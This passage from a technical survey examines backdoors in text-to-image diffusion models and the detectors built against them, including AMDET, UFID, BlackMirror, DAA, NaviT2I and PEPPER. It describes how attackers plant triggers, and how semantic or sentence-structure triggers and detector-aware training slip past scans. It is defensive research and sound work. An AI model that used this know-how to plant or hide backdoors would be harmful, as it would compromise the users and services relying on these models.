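Wang and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows about the detector and penalises feature assimilation during backdoor training. The attack still worked in at least 97.5% of cases, and AMDET still caught 96% to 97% of the encoders. An attacker who wants one trigger to override any prompt probably cannot avoid making the tokens alike, at least with a simple penalty. They tested 75 models at each penalty strength but did not test more inventive attacks.

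The FPR of 13% is a bigger problem in practice, because the method wrongly flags about one clean CLIP encoder in eight. The clean encoders were also an easier group than the files on a sharing site. Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned them on general photo captions, so none contained an activation word like those in harmless character adapters that change the text encoder. Such an adapter might still pass, because its activation word normally adds a character to the scene without erasing the rest of the prompt, but Wang and colleagues did not test adapters.

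AMDET covers CLIP-type text encoders, and only backdoors in which a fixed trigger turns any prompt into the target. Rickrolling's target-prompt version fits. Its target-attribute version, which may only make the scene black-and-white, fits badly because the words of the prompt keep most of their separate meanings. A trigger that works only beside one particular word also fits badly.

The search cannot find a backdoor that is only in the denoising network, such as VillanDiffusion's or PoisonLoRA's. Because the text encoder is clean, $f$ and $f_{\text{anchor}}$ produce identical outputs for every $v$, so the third term of the loss provides no signal to guide the search. Checking such a model would require a similar search through the cross-attention layers or the finished images, which Wang and colleagues do not attempt.

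### Working backwards from an image

A separate set of tools performs prompt inversion, which means recovering a prompt from a picture. These tools return text that a person can read or type, so they solve the problem of finding words, which AMDET avoids. Their original uses include tracing where an image came from.

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEZ, the usual point of comparison. PEZ uses CLIP to score how well a prompt matches an image. It keeps a continuous embedding for each position in the prompt, improves the embeddings by gradient descent on that score, and projects them onto the nearest vocabulary tokens at every step. The resulting prompt consists of real tokens but is often incoherent.

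Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EDITOR*, tackle the incoherence by working on the text encoder's output, after the encoder has combined the words into a whole. Their method starts with a caption from an image-captioning model and encodes it as an embedding $c$. It then renders an image from $c$ and a fixed starting noise $n$, compares it with the target image $x$, and adjusts $c$ to reduce the difference:

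$$c^* = \arg\min_c\, \mathcal{L}\big(\text{render}(c, n),\,x\big)$$

A separate model, trained to turn embeddings back into sentences, drafts the prompt and revises it repeatedly until the prompt's embedding is close to $c^*$.

Li and colleagues tested 100 images from each of three collections on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On photographs from COCO, images made from EDITOR's prompts had a CLIP similarity of 0.796 to the originals, against 0.745 for PEZ. The difference in readability was much larger. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, was 81 for EDITOR's prompts and 8,838 for PEZ's.

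To find a backdoor, these tools need the target image, which a defender inspecting an unknown model does not have. Even with the image, the easiest prompt to find is a plain description of it rather than the trigger. Suppose that someone finds an unexpected cat among the pictures from a MasqLoRA adapter. The prompt that best matches the image is "a photo of a cat", but the defender is looking for the trigger, "a cool car". PEZ scores its candidates with a CLIP model that is separate from the adapter, so nothing in its score favours the trigger. EDITOR renders with the model under study, so it could in principle find the trigger, but its starting caption already contains "cat". Li and colleagues did not try it on a backdoored model.

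Prompt inversion is more promising for describing what is odd about a set of images already in hand. *Beyond the Prompt* (Zheng and Fang, 2026) considers backdoors that add an unrequested detail to ordinary prompts, such as a red tie on every president. Given a prompt and a set of images, the auditor looks for ten tokens that, when added to the prompt, make it match the images best according to CLIP. The search method, EmbGA, is a genetic algorithm that maintains thousands of candidate strings, blends pairs of them in the embedding space, projects each result onto the nearest tokens and keeps the strings that score well.

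Zheng and Fang compared seven methods, including EmbGA and PEZ, on six hidden concepts with 500 images each. A language model rated each recovered token 1 if it named the concept, 0.5 if it hinted at it and 0 if it was unrelated. With a large search budget, EmbGA averaged 0.088 and PEZ 0.024. Even EmbGA's score is equivalent to fewer than one token in ten naming the concept.

The task is difficult partly because ten tokens have to describe a whole set of images. The test was easier in another way, because the images came from Midjourney, a commercial image generator, using prompts that spelled out the concept. The test involved no backdoored model, and success would have revealed the target rather than the trigger. Zheng and Fang advise treating the recovered strings as candidate descriptions.

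### False triggers and the need for a clean comparison

Their results also illustrate a problem with any powerful text search, which is that it can find strings that CLIP rates highly but that mean little to a person. Two gradient-based methods, AutoPrompt and GCG, matched the images best when every method was limited to 100 candidates. But their recovered tokens scored lower for relevance (0.035 and 0.056) than those from methods that used a language model to suggest words (0.077).

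There are about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens, so a text search is as likely to turn up adversarial inputs as the search for noise triggers was. Jiang and colleagues could largely reject the adversarial inputs they found by looking at the images. The natural feature in clean CLIP is harder to dismiss because, like a planted backdoor, it produces nearly identical images for many different prompts.

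The defender therefore has to check whether an input steers the suspect model but not a clean one. AMDET includes this comparison in its search through an anchor model. Wang and colleagues removed one term of the loss at a time to measure its effect. Without the anchor term, AMDET detected none of the backdoored encoders. Presumably the search settled each time on natural features that the suspect shares with clean CLIP, and the curvature test then rejected them. Without the assimilation term, the TPR fell to 49%.

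The anchor did not remove all false triggers. With the complete loss, precision in this experiment was 76% and TPR was 97%. Lowering the curvature requirement from 80% to 60% positive values reduced precision to 63%, so the curvature test was still removing many false alarms that the anchor had missed. One likely reason the anchor missed some is that harmless fine-tuning also makes an encoder differ from the official one, and the search can exploit those differences.

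With an adapter, the defender can use the known base model as the clean comparison and run every candidate trigger with the adapter on and off. This rules out features of the base model, but it doesn't rule out activation words, because they also act only when the adapter is on.

### Triggers that are not fixed strings

All of these searches look for a particular string of tokens or a vector that takes its place, but an attacker can use a trigger that doesn't depend on a fixed string. *Trigger without Trace* (2025) uses a sentence structure as the trigger rather than any single word, and swapping, adding or deleting words is meant to return the model to normal behaviour.

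*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) goes further with an attack called SemBD. Its trigger is a meaning made up of a subject, an action, an object and a setting, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, however it is worded. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the backdoor responded to all 100 paraphrases held out from training. Chen, Jiang and colleagues argue that earlier attacks are vulnerable because a defender can list candidate tokens and try them, which amounts to string matching, and that there is no string to match when the trigger is a region of meaning.

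Their measurements support this for single words. The backdoor never responded when a prompt lacked three of the four parts. A scan that puts one token at a time into "a photo of ..." supplies at most one part, so it would find nothing even with unlimited rendering time. They did not test the argument against a trigger search. The detectors they compared examine individual prompts, and the model-level defences they tried were further fine-tuning and pruning (deleting some of the weights).

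The objection is weaker against a search through meanings. Because paraphrases all work, the defender needs only one wording for each scene. With 1,000 plausible subjects, 200 actions, 1,000 objects and 100 settings, there are 20 billion scenes, which would take about 5,000 years to render at eight seconds each. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the backdoor also responded to 14.5% of prompts that lacked only the action and to 17.8% of those that lacked only the setting. A defender could therefore leave out the action and try 100 million combinations. This would take about 25 years on one card and would often miss the backdoor, since four images would show it only about half the time. That is still far too slow, but a method that could rank scenes without rendering them might make the search feasible.

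Optimising an embedding is another possible approach, and in principle gradient descent can find a region more easily than one isolated string. AMDET would not find SemBD's trigger, because SemBD changes the cross-attention layers and not the text encoder. No published method seems to recover a trigger of this kind from a model.

The strongest response so far is to check each incoming prompt for the trigger instead of searching for it. In an input-level version of their method, Liu and Zhang subtract the weights of a clean base model from those of the suspect model and measure how strongly the difference responds to each token of the prompt. On SemBD, this reached an AUC of 99.94% and caught all 500 triggered prompts while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless ones. The method needs a clean copy of the base model and, like every input-level detector, a prompt that already contains the trigger.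 Other input-level detectors do less well, and *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) reports that existing ones perform substantially worse when the trigger is implicit.

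## Comparing the images that a changed prompt produces

Elijah and Diff-Cleanse test a recovered noise pattern by checking whether it makes many images alike. A company that runs a text-to-image service can apply a similar check to its users' prompts without searching for a trigger. Changing the words of a clean prompt should change the picture, but if the prompt contains a trigger that controls the picture, changing the other words should make little difference. This form of input-level detection needs only black-box access to the model.

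### Scoring a prompt by how alike its images are

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *UFID*, built what they describe as the first black-box detector of this kind for diffusion models. It begins by making changed copies of the input. For a model that takes no prompt, the input is the starting noise $x$, and each copy adds a little fresh noise $\epsilon_j$:

$$x^j = x + 0.01\,\epsilon_j$$

Adding a little noise to an input leaves a noise trigger intact, but words can't be changed this way. For a text-to-image model, UFID instead appends a random phrase to the prompt, drawn from a pool of unrelated phrases such as "Iron Man" and "Kitchen Dish Washer". By default it makes four changed copies of the prompt. The model then generates five images, one from each copy and one from the original.

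As in Diff-Cleanse, CLIP's image encoder converts the images into embeddings $z_1, \dots, z_n$. The score is their average similarity over all pairs:

$$DS = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{m<k}\cos(z_m, z_k)$$

Five images make ten pairs. Guan and colleagues call the score graph density because they treat the images as points in a network whose links are weighted by similarity. Their printed formula omits the factor of 2, but they compare the score with an average similarity, so it is presumably an average too.

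UFID sets the threshold $\tau$ using 20 clean prompts. The model generates one image for each prompt, and UFID calculates each image's average similarity to the other 19. The largest of these averages becomes $\tau$. If a user's prompt scores above $\tau$, UFID rejects it. Otherwise the user receives the image made from the original prompt.

The similarity values in this example are invented. Suppose that UFID used only two changed copies of each prompt, so each prompt gives three images and three pairs. Suppose also that only three clean images set the threshold $\tau$, with pairwise similarities of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. Each image belongs to two pairs, so their average similarities are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, and $\tau$ is 0.65.

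| Prompt (invented) | Similarities of the three pairs | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: a dog on a beach | 0.62, 0.55, 0.48 | 0.55 | Passes, correctly |
| Trigger that replaces the whole picture | 0.96, 0.94, 0.95 | 0.95 | Rejected, correctly |
| Clean: the Eiffel Tower at night | 0.82, 0.78, 0.80 | 0.80 | Rejected, a false alarm |
| Trigger that only makes the picture black-and-white | 0.63, 0.57, 0.51 | 0.57 | Passes, a missed backdoor |

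Guan and colleagues justify the method with a causal argument. In a clean model, the input causes the image, so changing the input changes the image. In a backdoored model, the attack is a confounder, a common cause of both the trigger in the input and the target in the output. This creates a path from trigger to target that is separate from the normal path from prompt to image and remains when the rest of the prompt changes.

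That account is reasonable for backdoors that take over the whole picture. Guan and colleagues add a proof, but it is less helpful because it assumes that clean images vary more than triggered ones by a certain margin, then shows that some of the margin remains after adding noise. A defender would want evidence for the assumption, which is false for some backdoors.

Each decision requires the service to render five images instead of one. Guan and colleagues report only a slight slowdown for a typical 25-step sampler, presumably because a graphics card can render several images at once, but computation still rises about fivefold. Using fewer than four changed copies made the results less reliable.

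### How the score depends on the attack

For noise triggers, UFID's AUC was between 96% and 100% on models attacked with BadDiffusion and TrojDiff. For text triggers, Guan and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on two sets of captions, one describing faces and the other Pokémon. The AUC was 94% to 96% for VillanDiffusion, 90% to 91% for Rickrolling's target-prompt backdoor and 87% for its target-attribute backdoor. It was lowest, at 81% to 82%, for a personalization attack, which teaches the model to connect a trigger with the wrong object using only three to five pictures.

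The order of these results matches how much of the picture each backdoor fixes. VillanDiffusion always produces the same image. Rickrolling's target prompt was "a drawing of a bird with blue eyes", which allows some variety, and its target attribute only made the pictures black-and-white.

The image encoder also mattered. When Guan and colleagues replaced CLIP with an encoder trained to classify photographs, the AUC for VillanDiffusion on Pokémon captions fell from over 90% to between 64% and 68%. The encoder therefore needs to respond to the content of drawings as well as photographs.

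The UFID paper also simulates an attacker who mixes clean images into the target set so that triggered pictures vary more. UFID's performance fell as the share of clean images rose, but the backdoor also stopped producing its target. The experiment used a TrojDiff backdoor whose target was one picture of Mickey Mouse, so any added variety made the attack less successful. An attacker who only wants to change one object in each scene can let the rest of the scene vary without weakening the attack.

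### Clean images that are alike, and triggered images that are not

UFID did much worse in later tests. In *BlackMirror*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran it on eight backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.5, with prompts in the style of everyday photo captions. On average it caught 80% of the triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 49% of the clean ones. On eight further backdoors with other targets, it caught 66% and wrongly flagged 59%, which is hardly better than guessing.

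Some of the false alarms come from clean prompts that produce similar pictures however the user words them. Besides prompts for famous buildings, very detailed prompts can do this, since a stray phrase at the end may barely change the picture. An adapter's activation word might have the same effect, because it puts the same character in every picture.

The way UFID sets its threshold probably makes this worse. It uses 20 clean images from 20 different prompts, but the five images in a test come from versions of one prompt, so they should be more alike even when the prompt is clean. In Guan and colleagues' tests, every caption described a face or a Pokémon, so different prompts still gave similar pictures, which would have raised the threshold. Everyday scenes vary more and would lower it. UFID's false positive rate was 0% on one VillanDiffusion model and 66% on another with a different target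 image.

Missed backdoors have a simpler explanation. Li and colleagues measured the average similarity of the images for clean and triggered prompts:

| Backdoor | What the trigger changes | Clean prompts | Triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | The whole picture | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Rickrolling, target prompt | The whole scene | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| BadT2I, object | Dog to cat | 0.75 | 0.76 |
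| BadT2I, patch | Adds a small picture of a tower | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| BadT2I, style | Black-and-white | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Rickrolling, target attribute | Black-and-white | 0.80 | 0.81 |

In the last four rows, a triggered prompt raises the score by at most 0.02. No single threshold would separate clean from triggered prompts on all these models, since clean prompts on the VillanDiffusion model score higher than triggered prompts on the BadT2I models.

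Guan and colleagues had already found that UFID could not detect BadT2I's object backdoor. They proposed adding a second score, the negative of the CLIP similarity between the prompt and its image, because a picture of a bicycle is a poor match for a prompt about a motorbike. With both scores, the AUC was 94% for the object version, 90% for the patch version and 86% for the style version, on 100 prompts of each kind.

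Li and colleagues' measurements suggest that these figures are optimistic. On a BadT2I model, they found an average prompt-image similarity of 0.321 for clean prompts, 0.320 for the patch backdoor and 0.319 for the black-and-white one. The average fell further for the dog-to-cat backdoor, to 0.305, but a detector based on this similarity caught only 56% of the triggered prompts and flagged 44% of the clean ones. The two groups used different targets and prompts, which may explain part of the disagreement, but average differences of 0.001 and 0.002 still give a detector little signal.

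### Checking which parts of the picture do not match

Li and colleagues' alternative, BlackMirror, relies on two properties that a partial backdoor usually still has. The image contains something that contradicts the prompt, and the same contradiction returns when the prompt changes. The method has two stages, MirrorMatch and MirrorVerify, and needs neither training nor access to the suspect model's weights.

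MirrorMatch finds the contradictions. A language model, Qwen-8B, lists the objects that the prompt mentions. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which can answer questions about pictures, lists the objects in the image. It does this five times, and BlackMirror keeps only the objects that appear in at least half of the lists. The language model then matches the two sides, treating synonyms as the same object, and sorts everything into three groups:

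- safe objects, which are in both the prompt and the picture
- new objects, which are only in the picture
- lost objects, which are only in the prompt.

Li and colleagues put BadT2I's trigger, an invisible character, in front of the prompt "a dog sleeps on a bed near the window", and the backdoored model draws a cat. Suppose the picture also shows the bed, the window and a curtain. The bed and window are safe because the prompt mentions them, the cat and curtain are new, and the dog is lost.

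New and lost objects are common in clean images as well, since models often add a curtain or forget an umbrella. MirrorVerify therefore checks which contradictions last. It makes five versions of the prompt by deleting randomly chosen safe objects, such as the bed. The trigger is unlikely to be among them, because the safe objects are those that the model drew correctly. After the model has rendered the five versions, the vision-language model answers a question such as "Does this image contain a cat?" for each picture. BlackMirror takes the model's raw scores for the words "yes" and "no", $l_{\text{yes}}$ and $l_{\text{no}}$, and converts them into a probability:

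$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{l_{\text{yes}}}+e^{l_{\text{no}}}}$$

A new object's stability score is the average of $p_i$ over the five pictures, and a lost object's score is the average of $1-p_i$. BlackMirror flags the prompt if the highest score of any new or lost object exceeds 0.999. This threshold is very strict. For example, if the vision-language model gives a new object a probability of 1 in four pictures and 0.99 in the fifth, the score is 0.998, which is too low to flag the prompt.

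The vision-language model also checks the same pictures for patches and styles by answering whether any region looks pasted in and whether the picture has an artistic style that the prompt did not specify. For these questions, "yes" only has to score higher than "no".

Both methods faced the same prompts. The table gives the TPR, then the FPR, in percent:

| Backdoor | UFID | BlackMirror |
|---|---|---|
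| VillanDiffusion, fixed image | 83 / 0 | 100 / 28 |
| Rickrolling, dog to cat | 100 / 60 | 100 / 4 |
| BadT2I, dog to cat | 76 / 52 | 90 / 14 |
| EvilEdit, cat to zebra | 67 / 38 | 86 / 10 |
| Personalization, dog to cat | 74 / 52 | 96 / 0 |
| BadT2I, patch | 84 / 60 | 96 / 16 |
| BadT2I, black-and-white | 88 / 60 | 96 / 28 |
| Rickrolling, black-and-white | 65 / 68 | 100 / 20 |

BadT2I is designed to keep triggered images as varied as clean ones, which removes the consistency that UFID needs. BlackMirror caught 90% to 96% of the triggered prompts across BadT2I's three versions, with a false positive rate of 14% to 28%. EvilEdit and the personalization attack also let most of the picture vary, and BlackMirror clearly outperformed UFID on both. It did worse than UFID only on VillanDiffusion, where comparing whole images works better.

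The exact numbers are less certain than the overall difference. Li and colleagues say that they generated 200 prompts for each backdoor, but the percentages are consistent with about 50, so one extra false alarm would raise an FPR by roughly four points. Their text gives FPRs below 5% for backdoors that replace an object, but their results include 10% and 14%. The threshold of 0.999 gave the best balance between detection and false alarms on these same backdoors. At 0.5, BlackMirror caught every dog-to-cat prompt on the BadT2I model but flagged half of the clean ones. At 0.9999, it caught only half of the triggered prompts.

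Without the verification stage, the method's average FPR was 93%, and it flagged every clean prompt for seven of the eight backdoors. On VillanDiffusion, increasing the number of changed prompts from one to five lowered the FPR from 56% to 28%. Simply asking the vision-language model to judge the picture was much less accurate than the full method, so the improvement over UFID does not come only from using a more capable model.

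BlackMirror took 25.5 seconds per prompt on two RTX 3090 cards, against 24 seconds for UFID. Rendering takes most of the time in both, and BlackMirror had only about three suspicious objects to check per prompt. BlackMirror gives the operator a readable explanation, such as that dogs keep turning into cats, while UFID returns only a number.

On the second set of eight backdoors, BlackMirror averaged a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 11%. Its TPR was much lower, at 52%, on a BadT2I backdoor that turns motorbikes into bicycles. The matching step may be responsible, since the language model is instructed to treat two objects as the same if one is a typical instance of the other, and "bike" can mean either vehicle.

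Three other assumptions could fail. The first is that the defender's list of changes to look for includes the kind the backdoor makes. BlackMirror's list has only objects, patches and styles, so it might miss a backdoor that changed a person's expression or the number of people in the scene. The second is that deleting safe objects from the prompt leaves the trigger intact. If a picture triggered by SemBD still shows one part of the trigger scene, such as the setting, MirrorVerify may remove that part from the prompt and switch off the backdoor it is trying to confirm. The third is that the trigger produces something that the prompt did not request and that a vision-language model can detect.

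A false positive rate of 11% to 15% is also high for a public service, which would refuse about one in every seven to nine harmless prompts. White-box detectors that use the network's internal response can classify a prompt without generating extra images.

### Rewording the prompt so that the trigger fails

A service can also change prompts to break any trigger they contain, without checking whether there is one. In *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024) did this by making small edits before the text encoder processes the prompt. They replaced look-alike characters with ordinary letters, swapped some words for synonyms or translations ("white cat" became "white gato"), and added or removed letters at random ("beautiful car" might become "beautful car").

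On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the edits cut the success rate of Rickrolling and the personalization attack from 100% to 0%, and that of VillanDiffusion from about 100% to 28–30%. Chew and colleagues explained the result with a map of the text encoder's embeddings. The personalization attack had tied "beautiful car" to pictures of chow chow dogs, and the phrase's embedding had moved next to that of "chow chow". The embeddings of phrases once close to it, such as "beautiful automobile", had not moved, and those phrases still produced pictures of cars.

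The same researchers later showed in *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) that this does not hold for every attack, because backdoors can also respond to phrases close to the trigger. In an EvilEdit model where "beautiful cat" produces a zebra, "pretty neko" (*neko* is Japanese for cat) also produced one. On another EvilEdit model, whose trigger was "mb pen", the attack still succeeded every time after they replaced words with synonyms, and 99% to 100% of the time after a language model paraphrased the prompt. Their 2024 method reduced success to between 32% and 63%, depending on whether GPT-4o or CLIP judged the images, but it badly damaged the images because changing letters can turn "pen" into "pan".

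The difference could come from which part of the model each attack changes. EvilEdit changes the key and value matrices of cross-attention. A matrix gives nearly the same result for two embeddings that are close together, so an edit aimed at one phrase also affects phrases with similar embeddings. The personalization attack changes the embedding of the trigger itself and can leave nearby words alone. This explanation fits Liu and Zhang's finding that tokens with embeddings near the trigger's could often set off the backdoor in an adapter. Chew and colleagues present this effect on nearby phrases as a general property of backdoors, but their clearest evidence is for EvilEdit.

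PEPPER tries to move further from the original prompt. A language model, GPT-4.1, rewrites the prompt in words that differ in meaning but should produce a picture that looks the same, such as "beige beverage" for "latte coffee". This borrows from a technique for getting past content filters, in which "watermelon juice" stands in for blood. GPT-4.1 also lengthens the prompt with small details that do not change the scene.

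The extra length has a purpose of its own. Cross-attention divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens. If $M$ tokens share it equally, each receives $1/M$, so going from 5 tokens to 25 reduces the trigger's share from 20% to 4%. Equal shares are a poor assumption for the strongest triggers, since a trigger can draw most of the attention to itself. But the undefended success rates do fall with longer prompts for most attacks. The table gives the share of triggered prompts, in percent, whose images GPT-4o judged to contain the target. The short prompts are phrases such as "a photo of beautiful cat", and the long ones are ordinary photo captions that include the trigger:

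| Attack and trigger | Short, no defence | Short, PEPPER | Long, no defence | Long, PEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, look-alike o | 94 | 0 | 52 | 0 |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 100 | 100 | 97 | 73 |
| VillanDiffusion, "sks" | 53 | 0 | 39 | 3 |
| Personalization, "beautiful car" | 100 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 100 | 21 | 5 | 5 |
| EvilEdit, "mb pen" | 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

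PEPPER stops most of these attacks. Its low figures for EvilEdit on long prompts are weak evidence because the backdoor already failed there without any defence, so the short prompts are a fairer test. PEPPER barely affects the attack on "latte coffee", which seems to have tied the backdoor to the look of the drink as well as its name. A rewritten prompt that describes a creamy, caramel-coloured milk drink may therefore still trigger it. Results were similar when Chew and colleagues rewrote long prompts with Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

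Prompt length could also affect the detectors. UFID appends a phrase to each copy of the prompt, which could dilute a weak trigger enough for the backdoor to fail in some copies. The images would then differ as they do for a clean prompt. BlackMirror deletes words, which should reduce dilution and help detection. Neither group tested this directly.

PEPPER needs one call to a language model and one rendered image per prompt, so it takes much less computation than either detector. However, it changes every prompt, including the clean ones, and this raises the FID. On long prompts, the FID rose from about 23 to 32 for most of the models, and on short prompts for the "beautiful cat" model it rose from 22 to 50. Chew and colleagues attribute most of the rise on short prompts to differences in style.

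Some rewrites change more than a prompt's style. In one example, GPT-4.1 rewrote "a photo of sks" as a photograph of sporting rifles, since SKS is also the name of a rifle. Adapter makers often choose a meaningless string as the activation word, so a service that rewrote every prompt could stop harmless adapters from working.

PEPPER's rewording and UFID's detection complement each other, since UFID is strong on VillanDiffusion, where PEPPER is weak. With both in use, the attack success rate on short prompts was 0% for every trigger when GPT-4o judged the images. When CLIP judged them, it was still 30% for "beautiful cat" and 12% for one VillanDiffusion trigger. It is unclear which judge is right, because the human check covered only images from long prompts. Three people judged 200 of those, and their majority verdict agreed with each automatic judge at least 98.5% of the time.

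PEPPER neither removes the backdoor nor detects it, so an operator who relies on it never finds out about the attack. An attacker could also prepare for PEPPER by training the backdoor to work in long prompts, a case that Chew and colleagues raise for future defenders to consider.

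## Watching the network's internal response to a prompt

UFID and BlackMirror take about 25 seconds per prompt because they render extra pictures. An operator who has the model's weights can avoid most of that delay by recording the denoising network's internal activity as it starts processing the prompt. Stable Diffusion usually takes 50 denoising steps to make a picture, and the fastest detectors of this kind need about as much computation as five to seven of those steps.

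### Attention maps that all take the same shape

Several detectors read the cross-attention maps, which record how well the image regions' queries $Q$ match the tokens' keys $K$:

$$M = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key, and the softmax turns each region's scores into shares that add up to 1. A token's attention map is the grid, often 16 by 16, of each region's share for that token. In a clean model, the map for "dog" is normally brightest where the dog will appear.

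T2IShield (2024), the earliest of these detectors, looks for prompts in which the maps of all the tokens have nearly the same shape. AMDET's feature assimilation is a similar effect in the text encoder. T2IShield generates the image once, collects the maps and applies one of two tests. The simpler test, FTT, uses the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries) to measure how alike the maps are, then compares the result with a fixed threshold. The other, CDA, uses a covariance matrix to summarise how the maps vary together and passes it to a classifier trained in advance.

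Both tests need the full 50 steps, so they give a result only when the picture is finished. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that they take 3.2 seconds per prompt on an RTX 4090, including the time to generate the user's picture.

T2IShield works well on backdoors that replace the whole scene. In the same researchers' tests, FTT had an AUC of 100% on Rickrolling and 89% on VillanDiffusion, but 57% on EvilEdit and 60% on BadT2I. Those two attacks change one object or part of the picture, so the other words keep their normal maps. Newer attackers also try to remove the trace. IBA, the attack from *Trigger without Trace*, uses a sentence structure as its trigger and adds a training penalty to keep the model's internal responses to triggered prompts close to normal.

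### An end token that changes too slowly

Dynamic Attention Analysis (DAA), by the four researchers behind T2IShield, measures how the attention maps change from step to step. It focuses on the end token, which CLIP puts after the last word and whose embedding summarises the prompt. With a clean prompt, attention shifts from the end token to the important words as the image forms, so the end token's map changes faster than the average map. With a triggered prompt, this shift is slower.

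Let $M_i^j$ be the map of token $i$ at denoising step $j$, counted from the start of generation, and let the end token be number $L$. The simpler version, DAA-I, computes

$$\Delta_i^j = \big\|M_i^{j+1}-M_i^j\big\|_F, \qquad \text{score} = \sum_{j}\Big(\Delta_L^j-\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{L-1}\Delta_i^j\Big)$$

where the sum covers a few early steps. It flags the prompt if the score is at or below 0.00048. That is almost zero, so the test amounts to checking whether the end token's map changes more slowly than the others do on average.

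DAA-S also takes into account that the maps influence one another. It treats each map as a point in a network and gives each pair of maps a weight $W_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, with higher weights for more similar maps. Each token then has a state $x_i$ that follows the equation

$$\dot{x}_i = \gamma_i x_i + c\sum_{k} W_{ik}\,(x_k-x_i)$$

The first term makes the state decay towards zero, and the second pulls it towards the states of tokens with similar maps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues set $c$ to 1 and $\gamma_i$ to −1 for ordinary tokens and −10 for the end token. DAA-S solves the equation numerically and compares the end token's rate of change with the average, as DAA-I does. Its average AUC was 87.7%, slightly higher than DAA-I's 86.2%.

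DAA stops after five or six steps. The simpler version took 0.32 seconds per prompt and the other took 0.41 seconds, about a tenth of T2IShield's time. Switching to the start token lowered the average AUC to between 64% and 67%, so the choice of token matters a great deal.

The DAA experiments used six backdoored models for each of five attacks, each model with a different trigger. They used prompts from four of the six to choose the settings and thresholds and tested on the other two, so DAA had always seen the type of attack but not the particular trigger. Training DAA-S on Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion alone gave an average AUC of 90% across all five attacks, higher than training on all five. Training on any one of the other three gave worse results than the simpler DAA-I. An operator who does not know which attack to expect therefore has no good way to choose the training examples.

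DAA was robust to some other changes. The researchers moved a text encoder with a Rickrolling backdoor from Stable Diffusion 1.4, where they had set the thresholds, to version 1.5 and to Realistic Vision, a heavily fine-tuned community model. DAA-S still scored above 90% on both. They also altered EvilEdit to leave the end token out of its edit, simulating an attacker who knows about the detector. The AUC of DAA-S fell only from 86% to 83%, while the attack's success rate fell from 80% to 56%.

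### Masking one word at a time

Attention maps cover only one kind of layer. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, by Zhai, Li and colleagues, introduces NaviT2I, a detector that uses activations, the numbers that the layers of the denoising network output. NaviT2I replaces one word of the prompt at a time with a blank padding token and measures how much the activations change. Replacing a trigger should change them more than replacing other words, because it switches off the backdoor.

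They first tried this with a crude measure, the share of activations above a fixed level, on 500 prompts for each kind of test. In models attacked with Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion, BadT2I and EvilEdit, masking the trigger changed the measure more than masking an ordinary word in a clean prompt. Masking an ordinary word in a triggered prompt had almost no effect with Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, where the trigger determines the whole picture. It did have an effect with BadT2I and EvilEdit, which explains why UFID and T2IShield perform poorly on them.

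The final version uses a more precise measure. For a prompt $c$ and a copy $c_k$ with word $k$ masked, NaviT2I adds up the differences over the layers:

$$\delta(c,c_k)=\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{n_\ell}\,\big\|A^{(\ell)}(c)-A^{(\ell)}(c_k)\big\|_1$$

$A^{(\ell)}$ is the output of layer $\ell$, $n_\ell$ is how many numbers it contains, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute differences. In convolutional layers, NaviT2I first averages each channel over the whole image. Masking "dog" also changes the meaning of a prompt more than masking "small", so the method divides by the distance between the two prompts' text embeddings $T$:

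$$V_k=\frac{\delta(c,c_k)}{\|T(c)-T(c_k)\|_2}, \qquad S(c)=\frac{\max(V)}{\text{mean}(V')}$$

$V'$ is the list of values without the top quarter. Suppose a prompt has six content words with invented values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 6.0. Removing the top quarter takes out 1.2 and 6.0. The other four average 1.0, so the score is 6.0. If the last value were 1.3 instead, the score would be 1.3.

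To set the threshold, the defender runs NaviT2I on clean prompts and takes the average score plus 1.2 standard deviations. This requires no triggered examples, which is an advantage over DAA and T2IShield. Because the multiplier is low, about 11% of clean prompts would exceed the threshold if their scores followed a normal distribution. On Rickrolling's target-prompt backdoor, NaviT2I had an AUC of 99.9% but classified only 91.2% of prompts correctly. If all the errors were false alarms, it flagged about 18% of the clean prompts.

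#### Why the first step can be enough

NaviT2I reads the activations only at the first denoising step. Zhai and colleagues justify this with a bound on how much the noise prediction can differ between two prompts $c$ and $c'$:

$$\big\|\epsilon(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon(x_t,t,c')\big\|_2 \le O\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\,e^{-1/(2\sigma_t^2)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the noise left in the image. The exponential factor is about 0.61 when $\sigma_t$ is 1, 0.14 when it is 0.5 and 0.004 when it is 0.3. Once the image is nearly finished, the network can predict the remaining noise from the image alone, so the prompt has little effect on the prediction.

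The bound assumes a well-trained model and an $\alpha$ above zero such that, for any image, the probability of any prompt is between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. If a backdoored model produces a target picture only when the trigger is present, seeing the picture makes the trigger almost certain, so $\alpha$ is close to zero and the bound gives little information. The theorem therefore explains ordinary prompts better than triggered ones.

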